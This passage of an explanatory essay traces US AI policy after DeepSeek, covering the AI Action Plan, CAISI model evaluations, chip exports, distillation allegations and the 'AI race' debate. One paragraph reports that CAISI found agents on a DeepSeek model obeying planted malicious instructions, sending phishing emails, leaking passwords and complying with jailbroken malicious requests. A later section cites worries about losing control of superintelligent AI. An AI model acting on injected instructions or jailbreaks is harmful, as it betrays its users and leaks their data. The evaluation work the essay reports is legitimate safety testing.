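Trump launched the plan in Washington that evening at an event that Sacks had organized. Sacks's fellow hosts of the All-In podcast were there. The event was called "Winning the AI Race", according to FedScoop (2025). Trump now used the word "race", which he had left out in January. He said that "America is the country that started the AI race" and that "America is going to win it", a line that the White House posted on its website. He accused Biden of having had a plan to lose the race, and ended by telling the audience that the race had just begun and that they would win it.

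Trump did not mention DeepSeek in his remarks at the AI summit. The name doesn't appear in the full transcript of the nearly hour-long speech in All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race Part 5*, though software produced that transcript and garbled some words. It is also missing from the long index of people and subjects in the official record, *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (Trump, 2025). The speech covered car emissions, women's weightlifting and the New York mayoral election, so he had time to mention DeepSeek.

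His account of the competition had also become more confident. "We're leading China very substantially" in AI, he said, while arguing that American companies should not have to pay for every book or article that their models learn from. He said that China didn't make its companies pay, and that Americans needed to play by the same rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* described him as "pointing to China's dominance in AI", which is close to the opposite of what he said. He did admit that China was ahead in electricity, saying that it had added 11 times as much generating capacity as the US in Biden's last year, and he promised to catch up.

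At Doral in January, Trump said that a Chinese company had found a cheaper method and that American companies should learn from it. In July he instead presented China as a rival, citing its looser copyright practice and new power stations as reasons to remove obstacles at home. He praised Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft for investing at least $320 billion in AI infrastructure that year, the kind of spending he had hoped in January to see fall. He partly echoed his earlier attitude when he joked with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the industry's electricity use: "Couldn't you do with a little bit less?"

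### Influence and hindsight

Official accounts trace the plan to the January order. The House Science Committee (2026), in a briefing paper for a hearing, described the plan as a response to that order that drew on the 10,000 public comments. A White House fact sheet from the launch, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, presents Trump's AI policy as a series of actions that began in his first term. But governments like to describe their policies as consistent, and an administration that blamed Biden for America's troubles had little reason to credit a Chinese company with changing its mind. The silence about DeepSeek in such documents is therefore weaker evidence against the remark's influence than the dates and the text of the order.

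Some accounts of the Doral speech added an "AI race", which makes Trump's remark sound in hindsight like an early draft of the plan. In the official transcript, the remark and the plan share only the themes of winning and dominating, and Trump had ordered a plan for "dominance" before he first spoke about DeepSeek in public.

The better case for influence is that DeepSeek made an existing policy more urgent and easier to defend. Sacks immediately cited it to defend the repeal of Biden's rules. In July 2026 he was still recommending light regulation and cited another Chinese model in support, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

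## How the warning and the race policy have held up since July 2025

### Cheaper AI and higher spending

At Doral, Trump hoped that American companies would get the same results from AI for less money. AI did become cheaper, yet the companies spent far more. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the sell-off. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 it was $115.8 billion, 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reported that Nvidia expected about $130 billion in the next quarter, excluding China. Investors had already regained confidence by July 2025, when Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, two weeks before the White House published its plan.

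Nvidia's customers have kept raising their budgets. Early in 2026, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet forecast capital spending of $490 billion to $520 billion for the year, most of it on data centers and their equipment. The $320 billion that Trump praised in July 2025 covered those three companies and Microsoft.

Use of AI grew faster than its costs fell, as the people who cited the Jevons paradox had expected. At the rate of improvement SemiAnalysis had estimated, a task from January 2025 needed about an eleventh as much computing by October 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly tripled in the same period, so by a rough calculation, a quarter's worth of new chips could handle about 30 times as many of those tasks, even if the chips had not improved. Companies used the chips for more demanding work. They trained bigger models and ran agents, programs that work through a long job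 and use far more computing than a chatbot does for one answer.

Trump also predicted that American companies would match DeepSeek's low costs, and that prediction has held up better. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. DeepSeek had regained some ground by May 2026, when its V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

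### How far behind DeepSeek is

The September results come from CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, which the AI Action Plan had requested. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

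DeepSeek's security weaknesses were more striking. In CAISI's simulations, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey planted malicious instructions, and some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

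Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is much more dismissive of DeepSeek than Trump's "wake-up call" remark. It is also in tension with another of CAISI's findings, that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so many developers evidently thought the models good enough.

CAISI's second evaluation, which covered V4 Pro, put a number on the gap. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

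P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then rescaled the ability scores so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
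| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only two months old. It did worst on the tests in the last three rows of the table, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. CAISI had committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, which makes it less likely that CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, chose those three to make DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

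Other measurements from 2026 make the gap look smaller. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst calculated that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3% on LiveBench, a general test, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) prominently reported the result. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) added that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

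A 3% difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability, because strong models bunch together near the top of an easy test. Their scores still differ widely on hacking tests. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The research group Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

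David Sacks guessed in January 2025 that the American lead was three to six months. The estimates for 2026 range from four to eight months. The methods behind these figures differ too much to show a trend, but DeepSeek is still behind the American companies and still competitive with them.

### Chips and electricity

The American lead in computing power is much larger. One of China's biggest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) bases this estimate on satellite images and public documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Huawei is expected to produce about 4% as much total computing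 power as Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes this shortfall partly to export controls.

China is in a stronger position on buildings and power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity in China, against 56 in the US by the end of 2026, though these figures include data centers that do no AI work. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese electricity generation that could narrow the gap further. Trump's worry about power stations in July 2025 was therefore reasonable, although China cannot make up for scarce chips with electricity alone.

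DeepSeek has started to rely on Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, the company said in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Answering users' questions is easier for a chip than training a model, but the Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible, what DeepSeek's chief executive said about Huawei in leaked remarks, and how close China is to training leading models without foreign hardware.

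### The allegations of copying

American companies have another explanation for how DeepSeek keeps up with fewer chips. They accuse it of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of this, and in February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was still doing it. That month Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

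DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of these, or about 1%. That is a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of tokens in V3's training data, but it could still matter, because DeepSeek's engineers had needed only several thousand worked examples to make R1's reasoning readable. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind their claims.

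DeepSeek gave its fullest reply earlier, during the 2025 peer review of the R1 paper, when its engineers told reviewers that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. That denial doesn't cover the later accusations about Claude. If those accusations are true, they explain how DeepSeek stays a few months behind more cheaply, but not how it could take the lead, because a company can only copy models that already exist.

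### American open models

In response to DeepSeek, some American companies began to give models away. Four days after the Doral speech, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025, two weeks after the White House published its plan, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI had said months before the plan appeared that it intended to release an open-weight model, so Altman's comment is better evidence of DeepSeek's influence than the release date.

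Sixteen months after the plan called for leading American open models, the leading ones were still Chinese. The most recent large release is Amazon's Ergo, which Amazon presented on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

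### Selling chips to China

Trump's chip policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license. It reversed this in July, about a week before it published the AI Action Plan, which called for tighter export controls. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

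Lutnick had given the administration's reasoning on CNBC that July. He wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping the best ones at home. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so each sale should make it harder for Huawei to attract developers. Nvidia can also spend the revenue on research.

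Critics reply that the sales would give away America's biggest advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It adds that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

The critics have the stronger argument in the short run. Lutnick's case works best if American chips take sales from Huawei, but Huawei can't meet the demand it already has in China. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad for that reason (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). While the shortage lasts, an H200 sold to China mostly adds to the country's computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip. DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips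 supports Lutnick's case, though, because it suggests that scarcity is driving Chinese developers to learn Huawei's system.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced Nvidia chips that they couldn't buy. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out that no limit applied to Chinese customers who used them remotely through cloud providers. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost this remote access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more.

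The two policies serve different aims, since selling chips to China helps the US win the largest share of the world market and restricting them helps it keep the most capable models. The administration can still reconcile the policies by saying that it sells China older chips and withholds the newest.

### Whether AI is a race

Two days after the Doral speech, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the strongest case for treating AI as a race. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he predicted that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything within a few years if companies could get millions of chips. Such systems could then help build better ones, so a country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, including in military power. On this view, a few months matter a great deal, and letting an authoritarian government build these systems first would be reckless.

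The United States and China may not be racing toward the same goal. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu argued in The New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on superhuman AI while China concentrated on using existing AI. The AI Action Plan does not clearly define winning. Its opening pages emphasize having the largest AI ecosystem and setting global standards, and a country could gain and lose that position repeatedly. Amodei's argument has a clearer threshold, but nobody knows where it is or whether the first country to cross it could stay ahead.

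Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman raise a more serious objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that if superintelligent AI would give its owner decisive power, a race to build it raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. Each government would have reason to attack before the other finished, and hurried developers would have less time for safety. They call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. On this view, the remedy is to make restraint verifiable, and racing harder only confirms the other side's fears.

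Vice President JD Vance gave the usual reply in a May 2025 New York Times interview when asked whether the US could pause if AI became dangerous. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on. That is a fair objection to a pause nobody can verify, but a much weaker reason not to try to make one verifiable.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that China's government is pursuing superintelligence for strategic dominance, and warns that American talk of a race could provoke one. Three days after the White House published its plan, the Chinese premier proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. Such proposals are easy to make, and DeepSeek's founder has openly said that he aims to build AI with general human abilities, though that is one company's goal rather than a national program. DeepSeek has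 also paid for an outside assessment of its safety, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and had no power to revise or veto the findings.

The race has become part of the federal bureaucracy. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties include assessing "the state of international SI competition" and helping to ensure American dominance of technical standards (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

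Some people who urged the US to go faster have become more cautious. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, responded to R1 by calling for faster American innovation. Giella quotes his recent warning that humanity could hardly keep control of AI that improves itself without constraint. On 4 December 2026, while explaining why he preferred the word "super", Trump said AI might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".
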